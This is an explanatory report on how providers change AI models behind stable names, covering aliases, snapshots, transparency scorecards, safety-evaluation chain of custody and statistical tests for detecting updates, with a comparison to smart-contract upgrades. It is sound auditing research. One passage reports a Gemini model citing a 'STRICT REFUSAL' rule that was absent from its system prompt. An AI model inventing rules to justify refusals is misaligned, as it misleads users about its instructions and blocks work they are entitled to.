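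An upgrade can also do damage by removing a function that other contracts call. One contract calls another by giving the name of a function and the types of its inputs. If an upgrade replaces withdraw(amount, account) with withdraw(amount), calls in the old form will fail, and they will keep failing if nobody can upgrade the contract that sends them. This kind of mismatch caused the freeze at Aave. People can be exposed to it without knowing, because a single transaction often involves several contracts. Jin and colleagues found that the median contract transaction in 2024 involved four.

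Wang and colleagues found 3,923 removed interfaces of this kind and 617 cases in which a function's output had changed. Most removals probably harm nobody. Liu and colleagues counted 4,334 changes that could break other software, but found only 584 transactions in which something broke. The 3,923 removals are best read as risks, as are the 31,407 upgrade-related issues that Wang and colleagues counted in total. Nearly two-thirds of those issues are contracts that leave the standard slot for an administrator's address empty, often because the owner handles upgrades instead.

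None of the incident categories covers failure to tell users, and it is hard to find a loss on the list that a public notice would clearly have prevented. Malicious code accounts for 14 incidents and about $115 million. Most of these began with a stolen private key, and a thief would not announce an upgrade. A block explorer could still reveal the upgrade, but often too late. At Ankr, an upgrade removed the check on who could create tokens, and someone exploited the change immediately. The SafeMoon upgrade is among the best documented because UpgradeHub has a side-by-side comparison of the two versions, but it isn't clear whether anyone could have seen the comparison before the theft.

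Better visibility would help most when users have time to act on it. Some attackers add a malicious function and leave the rest of the contract working so they can keep profiting without drawing attention. Wang and colleagues also found 3,065 upgrades that introduced code letting an owner or another chosen account transfer assets at will. Many of these upgrades may have a legitimate purpose, such as recovering funds in an emergency. Dana would still want to know about such a change to her vault while she could withdraw her remaining 8 ether.

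## What a model's name tells its users

The insurance company has no ledger to check, so its main public clue about harbor-2 is the name, along with whatever the provider has promised about that name. These promises vary by provider, and two similar names can come with different promises.

### Names that look alike

Anthropic's model names claude-sonnet-4-5 and claude-sonnet-4-6 differ by one digit, but the first is an alias and the second is a snapshot. Anthropic stopped putting dates in its model names with the 4.6 generation, and its documentation now corrects the "common misconception" that an undated name will follow the newest model. Customers have some reason to think so, because Anthropic's undated names used to work much like that. According to the 2025 version of Anthropic's *Models overview*, the company moved its aliases to each new snapshot, typically within a week of release.

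OpenAI has also released models under undated names, with less explanation. On its reference page *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI promises that snapshots let customers "lock in a specific version" so that performance and behaviour stay consistent. In early September 2026, the only name on the page was gpt-6-astra, in a combined list of snapshots and aliases. The name is most likely its own snapshot, as Anthropic's newer names are, but customers have to guess.

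OpenAI sometimes uses the word "snapshot" for a name that can point to different models over time. On 24 November 2026, it announced an update to "the chat-latest snapshot", a name that points to the newest model in ChatGPT and that OpenAI plans to keep updating. This was the fourth time the name had been pointed to a new model, and OpenAI recommends other models for production use. Nothing in the name gpt-5.6 suggests that it is an alias, but OpenAI explained when it launched the GPT-5.6 models in July that requests for gpt-5.6 would go to gpt-5.6-sol.

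A version number can also give less protection than it appears to. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) examined what five model developers and the host Together AI had published about changes to their models by 29 October 2026. Google's changelog recorded that requests for gemini-3.7-flash had been going to gemini-3.8-flash since 8 October. A customer who had chosen 3.7 by number, perhaps to avoid a "latest" name, was using 3.8. Google had announced the change, but Facchini found no sign of it in the model's responses, so customers had to read the changelog to find out.

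Hosts redirect names too. Abraham and Bucknall found that Groq automatically sends requests for older names in Meta's Llama family to newer variants.

The model behind a name can change many times. DeepSeek's deepseek-chat has been available continuously since May 2024, and its ten releases came about two months apart on average. DeepSeek also had a name for programming, deepseek-coder, and upgraded both names to the same model, DeepSeek V2.5. It kept both names so that customers' software would keep working without edits.

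An alias is attractive mainly because software that requests it gets a newer and usually better model, whereas software that requests a retired snapshot gets an error. An alias is a problem for customers who tested one particular version. If the insurer had tested deepseek-chat in June 2024 and still relied on the results in December 2025, those results would have been for a model it no longer used.

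When a model is retired, customers may be unsure how its dated and plain names are connected. OpenAI has told customers that it will shut down gpt-5-mini-2025-08-07 on 10 December 2026. A customer asked in *Clarification needed*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, whether the plain name gpt-5-mini would disappear too. If the plain name still works after the shutdown, it will have to point to another model, and software that uses it could switch models without producing an error.

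### What can still change under a snapshot

Anthropic makes the most explicit promise, which is not to update "the weights or configuration" of an existing model ID. But it makes exceptions for routing, filters and sampling, so "configuration" covers less than a customer might expect. If customers notice a difference under a stable name, Anthropic says an infrastructure update is the most likely cause, but it doesn't say which component changed or when.

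Anthropic did give a date for one change of this kind. Facchini records that the company brought back its model Claude Fable 5 on 1 July 2026, after it had been unavailable for almost three weeks, with the same weights and a new safety filter. Anthropic kept its promise about weights, but the new filter might have blocked a request that the old one let through.

OpenAI's promise sounds broader, since it covers performance and behaviour. But according to Facchini, OpenAI also states that it changes its infrastructure configuration a few times a year and that this can alter the output of an unchanged model, which is hard to reconcile with the promise. The image repair in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna in September also changed results, though the models' names stayed the same.

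The service behind a dated model name can also gain features after that date. On 20 August 2026, OpenAI added support for transparent backgrounds to its image model under both gpt-image-2 and the dated name gpt-image-2-2026-04-21. Customers had to switch the feature on, so it probably disturbed nobody.

A snapshot should still protect the insurer from replacements like the repeated ones behind deepseek-chat, but the gemini-3.7-flash case shows why it is worth checking that the provider has promised to keep a versioned name fixed.

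According to AWS's *Available models*, Claude Platform on AWS uses the same model identifiers as Anthropic's own API. Amazon's other service for Claude, Bedrock, adds a prefix. Matching names make it easy to move software between companies, but customers still have to check whether the filters and other settings match.

A model may also remain available through one company after another has retired it. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, and Abraham and Bucknall found that Bedrock listed the model until 10 September, 143 days later.

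### Version data in the response

An API can return technical data with each answer, such as a timestamp, the name of the model that produced the answer, or a "system fingerprint", a code for the configuration that ran. If the insurer requests an alias and the response includes the name of the dated snapshot behind it, the insurer's software can detect the day the alias switches to another snapshot, but only if it saves the name from every response. *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (2026), a study of whether language models give reliable measurements, therefore requires audit records to include the returned name.

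Before running its main tests, the study used 270 calls to check whether several providers' APIs worked as documented. It found four contradictions of the documentation. APIs rejected requests over two settings they should have ignored, one model's answer ran to 39 times a supposedly firm length limit, and a field that should have contained data came back empty. The insurer should therefore check that the version data arrives before building a monitoring system around it.

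Providers also publish machine-readable lists of their models. Anthropic's includes each model's capabilities, life-cycle stage and any scheduled retirement date. A contributor to *More detailed information about models*, another thread on OpenAI's developer forum, wrote that OpenAI's list does not indicate which names are aliases or what they point to, and described spending hours compiling information missing from the documentation.

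Even a precise version name may not be enough to predict how a model will behave. *the name is not the model*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, describes one person's comparison of a single model, Google's Gemini, through two routes that reported the same version. On one route, the model explained about one in ten refusals by citing a numbered "STRICT REFUSAL" rule, although the system prompt contained no such rule. On the other route, it never did. The model may have invented the rule, or a hidden part of the service may have supplied it, and a caller could not tell which.

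### The Silent Updates Scorecard

Abraham and Bucknall's Silent Updates Scorecard uses 29 questions to compare nine first-party providers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. The questions cover version names, changelogs, retirement, safety evaluations and whether outsiders can monitor the model. Four further questions apply to seven hosts.

One person scored the companies using public documents and ordinary API access, and linked each score to a quoted source. A co-author then checked whether the evidence justified the scores but did not independently rescore the companies. When every provider scored zero on a question, the researchers searched for counterexamples before accepting the result. Much of the evidence dates from around May 2026, so the results do not reflect later changes such as the names of the GPT-6 models.

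| What the provider does | Providers |
|---|---|
| Uses names that include a version or date | 9 of 9 |
| Keeps a public changelog or release notes | 8 of 9 |
| Publishes safety results as numbers | 7 of 9 |
| Documents a snapshot that customers can pin | 5 of 9 |
| Publishes in one place which snapshot each alias means | 2 of 9 |
| Marks safety-relevant changes in its changelog | 2 of 9 |
| Names the exact API model that a safety report evaluated | 1 of 9, in part |
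| Lets outsiders match an API answer to a safety evaluation | 0 of 9 |
| Ties its usage policy to particular model versions | 0 of 9 |
| Discloses which snapshot serves its chatbot | 0 of 7 |

Providers earned an average of 16.4 out of 37 possible points. OpenAI earned the most, with 23, and Meta the fewest, with 8, although Meta's API had a waiting list for part of the study and some of its features were hard to check. Cohere's 22 points were a slightly higher percentage of the points available to it than OpenAI's 23, because Abraham and Bucknall left out the two chatbot questions for companies without a comparable chatbot. Small differences in the ranking therefore mean little, and the individual answers are more informative than the totals.

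Companies announce new models and prices more reliably than they describe changes to models already in use. Fewer than half of the nine companies document changes in behaviour for each version. (The paper says four in its text but three in the score beside it.) So the insurer could find a changelog at almost any provider and still not find the entry it needs.

The chatbot result matters to people who try a model in a free application before paying for the API. On 9 July 2026 OpenAI announced that it was introducing GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT. Customers could learn the model's family from the announcement, but providers earn credit on the scorecard only for naming a dated snapshot. The name chat-latest helps API customers somewhat, but it can't identify a fixed version because the model it refers to changes. Among the providers with chatbots, only Mistral includes chatbot updates in its developer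 changelog.

Six of the seven hosts met three of the four criteria written for hosts, and Fireworks AI met two. With only four criteria, the scores barely distinguish the hosts. Hosts most often omitted technical details about how they had altered a model to run it, such as the precision of the weights.

All these scores measure what companies publish, and missing documentation is not evidence of hidden changes. A provider that keeps no changelog would get zero for that item whether it altered its model every week or never. Abraham and Bucknall therefore warn against reading a low score as evidence of misconduct. A high score does not rule out undisclosed changes either, because a company with pinned snapshots and a detailed changelog could still leave something out of it.

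Wang and colleagues could measure what explorers missed because they had a separate list, from the ledger, of contracts that had changed. Abraham and Bucknall had no such list for models, which is the main difference from the count of contract upgrades. They suggest that future studies could measure the share of deployed versions that have no changelog entry, which would be the nearest equivalent. Someone would have to monitor the APIs continuously to find those versions, and any version they missed would also be missing from the total.

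### Linking an answer to a safety evaluation

When they release a model, many providers publish a system card or model card that reports the results of tests for dangerous abilities and harmful answers. Suppose the insurer reads such a report on harbor-2 and wants to know whether it applies to the model now summarising its letters. The insurer needs a chain of custody, a link that outsiders can check between the model in the safety report and the model behind the API.

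Abraham and Bucknall checked whether each provider's latest safety report gave a unique identifier for the model it evaluated, whether customers could call the model by that identifier, and whether the methods were clear enough for someone else to repeat the tests. They did not find all three at any of the nine providers.

OpenAI's forty-page system card for GPT-5 gives safety scores for several variants, including gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main. API customers could call names such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, but the card did not state which variant that was. An auditor might make a reasonable guess from the date, but could not confirm it.

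The gap was wider for gpt-5-main, the faster variant. In *Feature Request*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a researcher asked for a dated version of the model so that published results would stay reproducible. Another developer had found that gpt-5-chat-latest, a name whose underlying model can change, worked best for their product, and complained that they couldn't pin it to one version. The safety scores for gpt-5-main were therefore for a model that these developers couldn't request by a fixed name.

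Anthropic comes closest to passing the first step. According to its system card for Claude Opus 4.7, the company ran its evaluations on the final released snapshot. Some of the figures for dangerous capabilities, however, are the highest result from several internal snapshots, including versions without safeguards. Reporting the highest result is a cautious way to judge danger, but the figure may not describe the model that customers use, so Anthropic gets only partial credit on the scorecard.

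Even if harbor-2's responses carry the exact snapshot name in the safety report, the insurer can't be sure that the API is serving that snapshot. The provider's software writes the name, which doesn't prove that the weights, system prompt and filters are the ones the provider tested. Among the services in the sample, only the host Replicate offers stronger evidence, by labelling each deployment with a content hash, a code computed from the deployed files.

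The second step can fail later, when an old snapshot becomes hard to reach. On 18 September 2026, Google restricted its Gemini 2.5 models to customers who had actively used them before, to save capacity. An auditor who had never used those models could no longer repeat an old test on them, even though the names still worked for existing customers.

Seven of the nine companies publish numerical results from their safety tests, and six compare the safety of successive versions. Their reports may accurately describe the models they tested, but the insurer can't establish whether harbor-2, as served today, is one of those models.

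A second audit reached the same result with a somewhat different sample. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, a paper at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, reviews the documentation of seven model developers and six hosts. None of the thirteen met its full standard for a chain of custody. The standard includes a versioned name for the evaluated model, an identifier for the served version that is visible to customers through the API, and a clear account of which changes lead the company to repeat its evaluation or narrow its earlier safety claims. The last requirement is demanding, so a provider could fail the audit without hiding anything about its current model.

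The ICML paper adds four small experiments on live services, which show how a safety report and a deployed model can come apart:

- The first looked at answers that steer a risky request towards something safer without refusing it. An evaluation that counts only refusals could overlook this behaviour, or a change in it.
- Another compared endpoints for DeepSeek V3 and found that behaviour varied between them.
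- A third compared languages within one deployment. Behaviour varied there too, so a safety test in English may be a poor guide to answers in another language.
- In the last, the researchers repeated prompts for 30 days, using settings meant to remove randomness, and found that behaviour could vary over time.

Only the last of these bears directly on silent updates, and it can't identify one by itself. As Abraham and Bucknall point out, such settings reduce random variation without guaranteeing that the same snapshot stays in place. The ICML researchers could not cleanly attribute the differences to any one mechanism, because the public can't tie the deployed systems to particular evaluated models. The language result doesn't require any change, since a single model can behave differently in English and Hindi.

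### What the contracts promise and forbid

A promise in a provider's documentation is weaker than one in a contract, because the provider can edit the documentation at any time. Facchini read the public terms of the same six companies and found no clause that guarantees a stable model or requires the company to announce changes. Every contract reserved the company's right to change or discontinue the service. OpenAI's terms let customers leave if the company materially reduces the service's functionality, and Google's terms allow it to discontinue any API at any time without liability.

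Facchini sums this up as a right to leave without a right to a stable model. One person classified the passages, with help from a language model, so another reader might judge some of them differently. Large customers may also negotiate private contracts with stronger terms. For example, an insurer that depends heavily on harbor-2 could ask for a clause listing the components the provider must keep fixed.

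If the provider won't promise stability, the insurer could test the model regularly or rely on outside researchers to do so. Contracts can also restrict this testing. Abraham and Bucknall judged that six of the nine first-party providers restrict benchmarking, which means running standard tests and comparing the results. Cohere explicitly bans using its service for "any other benchmarking or competitive purposes". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have broader clauses against using their services to develop competing products. Among hosts, Together AI prohibits "competitive analysis or benchmarking".

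Counting all six companies together probably overstates the restriction. A clause about competing products could plausibly cover a rival laboratory's tests, but it less clearly covers an insurer checking its own summaries or a university auditing a model for bias. The scorecard counts both explicit bans and clauses about competing products as failures to permit benchmarking, so its six include five companies whose terms do not mention benchmarking directly. Cohere has the most explicit ban, yet also the highest percentage on the scorecard.

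At least one company has enforced such a clause. In July 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its API under a clause about competing products, and Abraham and Bucknall cite press reports that benchmarking was among Anthropic's concerns. The two companies are direct competitors, so the dispute is weak evidence of how a company would treat an independent auditor.

Academic researchers test these services and publish what they find. Facchini's study used 248,400 API calls to models from five developers, four of which Abraham and Bucknall count as restricting benchmarking. The clauses have therefore not stopped outside testing, though they may discourage people who depend on access. An insurer whose product runs on harbor-2 has more to lose from a cancelled account than a researcher who needs the model for a month.

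Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbour for people who run benchmarks in good faith for research, auditing or governance. To qualify, testers might have to disclose their methods, have no commercial purpose and notify the provider within a set period. A ban on commercial purposes could exclude the insurer, even if it published its results. If testers had to give notice before a test, the provider could give their accounts a better model than other customers receive.

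## Telling a changed model from ordinary variation

Suppose the insurer thinks harbor-2's summaries have got worse. It sends an old letter to the API again and gets a different summary from the one it saved in the spring. The difference is very weak evidence of a change, because an unchanged model's answers vary too. The insurer needs many answers from each period, and has to check whether the two sets differ more than two sets from an unchanged model would.

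### Why an unchanged model gives different answers

Much of the variation is deliberate, because the serving software samples each token from the model's probabilities. Those probabilities come from scores called logits, and a setting called the temperature controls how often the software picks the less likely tokens. If token i has the logit z_i, its probability at temperature T is

P(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

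If only two tokens are possible, with logits of 2 and 1, the software picks the first 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 and more than 99.99% of the time at 0.1. At 0, it always picks the token with the highest logit.

Most hosted models don't give repeatable answers, even at a temperature of 0. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical post from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes asking a large open model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of 0. The model gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens, which ended partway through a sentence about Feynman's birth. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

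These differences come from rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can affect the total. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracts 10^20, it gets 0, because 0.1 is too small to register next to such a large number. If it subtracts 10^20 from 10^20 first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. The 16-bit formats in which many models run round more coarsely than 32-bit ones, as *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains. Different hardware can also give slightly different results, even in the same format.

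On a busy service, the order of addition also depends on other customers' requests. Servers process requests in batches to save time, and chips divide their sums differently for batches of different sizes. *LLM-42* (2026) describes how the same request can end up in a different batch on every run. The insurer's letter might therefore get a different summary at nine in the morning, when more people are using the service, than at midnight.

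Thinking Machines found that the variation comes mainly from changes in batch size, rather than from parallel processors finishing in an unpredictable order, as people often assume. A server that receives exactly the same batch of requests normally produces exactly the same results. When the company rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected them, all 1,000 answers were identical. However, in a speed test on a smaller model, the rewritten version took 42 seconds and the standard software took 26, so providers may reasonably prefer the standard software.

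Most rounding differences are too small to change which token is most probable. But according to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), when the top two tokens have almost the same probability, a tiny difference can reverse their order, and the rest of the answer may then diverge.

### Noticing a change by grading answers

The most direct approach is to grade answers from before and after the suspected change and compare the grades. The test's false-alarm rate is how often it reports a change when there was none, and its power is how often it detects a change that happened. Researchers commonly accept a false-alarm rate of 5% (the "significance level") and aim for a power of at least 80%.

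Suppose 94% of harbor-2's summaries used to be accurate and only 90% are now. The standard formula for comparing two percentages gives the number of answers the insurer must grade in each period:

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.94 × 0.06 + 0.90 × 0.10) / 0.04² ≈ 720

The 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The second bracket measures how much the grades vary by chance, and 0.04 is the fall in accuracy. If the insurer graded only 100 summaries from each period, it would notice the fall less than one time in five.

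The number of answers needed rises quickly as the change gets smaller. Detecting a fall of ten percentage points from 94% takes about 150 answers per period, but detecting a fall of two points takes about 2,550. The insurer has plenty of summaries, but somebody has to check them, and at five minutes each, 1,440 summaries would take 120 hours.

The insurer could reduce this work by sending the same letters in both periods, so that differences between easy and hard letters largely cancel out. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) cites research showing that such paired comparisons can be several times more powerful. But the insurer has to save letters and answers before it suspects anything, because once the provider has replaced the old model, nobody outside the provider can collect more answers from it.

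Frequent testing also produces more false alarms. With a 5% false-alarm rate, a weekly test of an unchanged model would raise two or three false alarms a year, and an hourly test would raise more than 400. Anyone who monitors a model continuously needs a much stricter threshold, which makes the test more likely to miss real changes unless they also collect more data.

### Comparing whole responses

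Researchers can avoid grading answers by checking only whether two sets of them look as though they came from the same model. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat this as a comparison of two probability distributions, P and Q. P might be the distribution of answers from an open model that the auditor runs from the published weights, and Q the distribution from the same model on a host's API. To look for an update instead, the auditor can use the API's earlier answers for P, which also works for models whose weights are private.

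Their test collects several answers to each prompt from both sources and compares them in pairs, token by token. Suppose each answer is 50 tokens long. Two answers from Monday match in 30 positions on average, two from Friday match in 32, and one from Monday matches one from Friday in only 25. Before scaling, the test statistic is

30 + 32 − 2 × 25 = 12

If the model had not changed, all three averages would be about the same and the statistic would be close to zero. The auditor then checks how often chance alone produces a value as large as 12.

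Counting matching positions is a crude way to compare texts, but it works well with few samples. Counting only identical answers would in principle catch any difference, but it would need far more data because two 50-token answers are so rarely identical.

Gao and colleagues tried the test on five open models, using 25 prompts that each asked the model to continue a Wikipedia passage. The altered versions were either quantized or watermarked. Watermarking adjusts word choices so that people can later identify the text. With about ten answers per prompt and a 5% false-alarm rate, the median power was 77.4%. The test was much weaker when the only change was from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers.

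The test also detected some changes unrelated to its prompts. Brief further training on computer code shifted one model's answers to the Wikipedia prompts enough for the test to detect the change more than half the time. This is encouraging for outside auditors, who seldom know what a provider has changed. It also suggests that even a narrow update can affect customers who don't need it.

*AgentProv* (2026) applies similar mathematics to AI agents, which can use tools such as a search engine or a calculator. It compares only how often a model picks each tool. With enough samples, the test can detect any change in those frequencies, but it would miss a change that affected only the wording of answers.

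When a model's weights are public, an auditor can run a copy to get a more detailed reference. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) request one answer per prompt from the API and generate 100 answers to the same prompt on their own copy of the model. They score each answer by how high its tokens rank among the local model's candidates, then find where the API's answer falls among the 100. If it scores higher than 37 of them, its position is 0.37. Over 100 prompts, the positions should be spread evenly between 0 and 1 if the API serves the same model, and will probably bunch together if it serves a different one.

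The researchers simulated a dishonest provider that sends some requests to another model, and averaged the rank-based test's power over every share of diverted traffic from 0% to 100%. When the other model was a 4-bit version, with heavily rounded weights, the test's average power was between 0.39 and 0.64 across three models, compared with 0.21 to 0.63 for equality testing. Neither test reliably detected the 8-bit versions, with averages of 0.16 or less. Hidden instructions to ignore safety rules were much easier to detect, and the rank-based test's average power was at least 0.86 for all six combinations of model and instruction.

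Changing only the hardware made little difference. When Zhu and colleagues ran the same models on another type of Nvidia chip, the rank-based test raised an alarm 6% to 9% of the time and equality testing did so 8% to 14% of the time, compared with their target of 5%. These rates are low enough for an occasional audit, but they would produce many false alarms in a test that ran every hour.

### Tracking log probabilities

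Some APIs return logprobs, the logarithms of the probabilities the model assigned to possible next tokens. These contain much more information than the chosen token alone. If a token's probability rises from 60% to 62%, an auditor who sees only the chosen tokens would need about 9,300 answers from before the change and another 9,300 from after it to detect the difference reliably. With logprobs, the auditor would see −0.48 instead of −0.51 in every response after the change.

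Logprobs also fluctuate because of rounding, so a single different value doesn't prove that the model changed. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, therefore compare averages. They send a one-letter prompt, "x", several times in each period and request a single token of output with its logprobs. For each token i, they take its average logprob in the first period, a_i, and in the second, b_i. With n tokens, the statistic is

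S = (1/n) × Σ_i |a_i − b_i|

Here is an invented example with three tokens and four requests on each day:

| Token | Monday's average | Friday's average | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The" | −0.50 | −0.60 | 0.10 |
| "X" | −1.60 | −1.45 | 0.15 |
| "It" | −2.30 | −2.25 | 0.05 |

The differences add up to 0.30, so S = 0.30 / 3 = 0.10.

A permutation test shows whether 0.10 is unusually large. If nothing changed, the labels "Monday" and "Friday" are arbitrary, and swapping them among the eight responses should give similar values of S. There are 70 ways to divide eight responses into two labelled groups of four. Suppose each logprob is within 0.02 of its day's average. The real division then gives 0.10, as does the division with every label swapped. Another 32 divisions give about 0.05, and the other 36 give close to zero. Only two of the 70 divisions give a value as large as the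 real one, so the p-value is 2/70, or about 0.03. This is below 0.05, so the test detects a change.

Chauvin and colleagues use ten responses from each period and many random shuffles. An API usually returns logprobs for only the 5 to 20 most likely tokens, so a token may appear in some responses and not in others. When a token is missing from a response, they give it the lowest logprob returned there, since its true value can't be higher.

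To measure how small a change the method can detect, the researchers built a benchmark called TinyChange. It consists of 58 altered versions of a model, some nearly identical to the original and others badly damaged. They made these versions by training the model further for 1 to 512 steps, deleting some of its weights, or adding random noise to the weights. They first tested the method on five open models, for a total of 290 altered versions, and mixed the test prompts with other requests to reproduce the noise of a busy server.

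Each method's score is its AUC, the chance that a comparison involving a changed model gives a higher statistic than a comparison of the original with itself. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect method 1. Logprob tracking scored 0.915, compared with 0.670 for equality testing. The gap was especially clear when weights were deleted. Logprob tracking reached an AUC of 0.9 with one weight in 1,024 missing, while equality testing reached it only when about half were missing.

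Equality testing scored low here, despite its earlier power of 77.4%, because many of the changes in TinyChange are much smaller than quantization. A third method, which used 100 multiple-choice algebra questions, scored 0.878. The difference between that and logprob tracking's score could be due to chance, but the algebra questions cost far more to run.

At GPT-4.1's prices, a year of hourly sampling would cost $0.14 with logprob tracking, $146 with equality testing and $332 with the algebra questions. The token counts in the paper imply that these prices cover one round of prompts an hour. A full comparison uses ten rounds on each side, so an auditor sampling at that rate would need 20 hours of data. Collecting ten responses every hour would raise the yearly cost of logprob tracking to about $1.40.

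For monitoring live services, Chauvin and colleagues set a much stricter rule than p < 0.05. They reported a change only when S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. This should prevent most false alarms, but it would also miss many of the small changes that the method caught in the laboratory.

The method's main limit is that most APIs don't return logprobs. The researchers sent requests to endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to models from more than 60 providers. Of the 710 endpoints that answered, only 164 (23%) returned logprobs. Providers can also make the method more expensive by requiring longer outputs. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models reached through OpenRouter, though not through its own API.

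The method can also miss changes that appear only later in an answer. For example, if a provider made harbor-2 end its summaries sooner, the first token might be the same. LoRA fine-tuning, a kind of further training that takes little compute and adjusts a model through a small set of added weights, was also hard for every method to detect. After one step, it had moved the weights of one small model about 3,000 times less than ordinary training had.

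### Prompts on the border between two answers

An auditor can get similar sensitivity from text alone by choosing prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) calls these prompts border inputs.

Suppose two tokens are tied, and an update raises one token's logit by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, that token's share of the answers rises from 50% to 50.25%, which is too small a change to notice. At a temperature of 0.001, the same update raises its share from 50% to 99.995%.

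The paper measures this effect with a signal-to-noise ratio. When only two tokens compete, its formula reduces to

(signal / noise)² = p(1 − p) × (d / T)²

where p is one token's probability, T is the temperature and d is how far the update moves the two logits apart. With a tie, p(1 − p) equals 1/4, so the ratio grows without limit as the temperature approaches zero. If one token has a clear lead, p(1 − p) shrinks much faster than T² does, and the ratio falls to zero. Most prompts therefore make poor tests at low temperatures, because a small update leaves the leading token in the lead.

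Two logits almost never tie exactly in theory, but limited precision rounds nearby values to the same number, and noise from batching can then change which token is chosen. This variation makes ordinary comparisons difficult, but it also makes these prompts easy to recognise. The researchers send random short prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keep as border inputs those that produce more than one answer. They found at least one border input on about three-quarters of 131 commercial endpoints, although the endpoints tested were among the cheaper ones on OpenRouter. Two endpoints were unsuitable because they hid the model's reasoning, which contains the first token it produces.

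The auditor first records many answers to a border input, and later sends it again. In its simplest form, the test raises an alarm if a token appears in one set of answers but not in the other. If k tokens are tied, and the auditor collects n1 answers at the start and n2 later, the false-alarm rate is at most

k(1 − 1/k)^n1 + k(1 − 1/k)^n2

When two tokens are tied, the model is equally likely to answer with either, and a false alarm occurs when all the answers in one set are the same. The researchers collect 50 answers at the start, so the chance that those all match is negligible. The chance that all n2 later answers match is 2 × (1/2)^n2. The false-alarm chance from one prompt is therefore up to 25% with three later answers and about 0.2% with ten.

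Missed changes are much less of a problem. If an update makes the model return the same token every time, the test can miss it only if all 50 of the original answers were also that token. The chance of this is (1/2)^50, or less than one in a trillion.

The working version of the method reduces false alarms by using five prompts, with three answers to each. For each prompt, it measures the distance between the old and new shares of each token, and it averages the five distances. Suppose two tokens originally split 50:50 on every prompt. Three answers from an unchanged model will split two to one 75% of the time, for a distance of 0.17, and will all agree 25% of the time, for a distance of 0.5, so the average distance is 0.25. If an update makes the model always choose the same token on each prompt, all five distances will be 0.5. If the prompts behave independently, an unchanged model would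 produce that result about once in 1,000 tests.

On a version of TinyChange with nine models, the method reached an AUC of 0.9 for $2.20 a year, almost as good as logprob tracking. That price covers a complete set of 15 answers every hour, so it is not directly comparable with the $0.14 for logprob tracking. The best version of equality testing scored 0.61 at the same $2.20 and needed $67 a year to reach 0.88. Border inputs also detected a single step of further training with an AUC of 0.87.

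### Honest settings and partial changes

An auditor who runs their own copy of an open model has to guess which settings an honest host would use. Hosts choose their own default temperatures and system prompts, and they may also exclude unlikely tokens or penalize repetition. They rarely document these choices, and each one changes the text. An auditor using a sensitive test can therefore conclude that a host is serving the wrong model when it has only chosen different settings.

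Gao and colleagues addressed a small part of this problem by accepting an endpoint that matched either the 32-bit or the 16-bit version of a model. But accepting more settings makes a real substitution harder to detect, particularly if it affects only some requests. If a host sends 10% of its traffic to a cheaper model, an auditor who makes ten requests has a 35% chance of never reaching that model.

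*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, tries to separate the two. An honest change of settings usually affects every answer a little, whereas a partial substitution mixes a few very unusual answers with many normal ones. The method has three steps:

1. The auditor runs the advertised model locally and measures how surprising each returned answer is. The score z is the answer's total surprise minus the total the model would expect, divided by the standard deviation. If an answer has a total surprise of 48, when the model would expect 36 with a standard deviation of 3, then z = (48 − 36) / 3 = 4.
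2. The auditor finds the single temperature at which the scores for the whole batch add up to roughly zero. This removes most of the effect of honest settings.
3. The auditor counts the answers whose score is still above 3, and compares the count with the highest that honest settings would normally produce. To find that limit, the researchers ran the model themselves under 16 to 19 plausible configurations.

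They tested the method on two open models, requesting either short answers of up to 30 tokens or longer ones of up to 400. In each simulated audit, 10% of the 200 answers came from another model. The main substitute for Qwen3.8-27B was the previous release, Qwen3.6-27B, and the main substitute for Gemma-4-31B was a related model that is cheaper to run.

| Advertised model | Length of answers | Power against the main substitute | Highest false-alarm rate on an honest endpoint |
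|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Short | 0.33 | 0.035 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Long | 0.69 | 0.002 |
| Gemma-4-31B | Short | 0.89 | 0.003 |
| Gemma-4-31B | Long | 1.00 | 0.069 |

Equality testing and the rank-based test had no power on the short answers once the researchers calibrated them for the same range of honest settings. A threshold high enough to avoid flagging any honest configuration also missed a 10% substitution. The comparison somewhat favours *API-TAIL*, because its developers adapted the competing tests themselves. But equality testing also detected nothing in a separate trial that followed its original sampling plan more closely, even when 25% of the answers came from another model.

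Much of the improvement comes from the second step, temperature alignment. Without it, *API-TAIL*'s power fell to zero in three of the four cases.

The results still depend heavily on the substitute. The researchers obtained Qwen3.6-27B from two companies. For long answers, the test's power was 0.69 when one company supplied the substitute, but never rose above 0.07 when the other did, even with 400 requests. An endpoint could therefore pass the test while serving a different model some of the time.

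The list of honest configurations also has to be complete. When the researchers left out repetition penalties, the test wrongly flagged the Qwen developer's own endpoint 27% of the time on short answers. Another host changes what customers receive by adding its own system prompt, but it documents this openly. The full test flagged its endpoint in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones.

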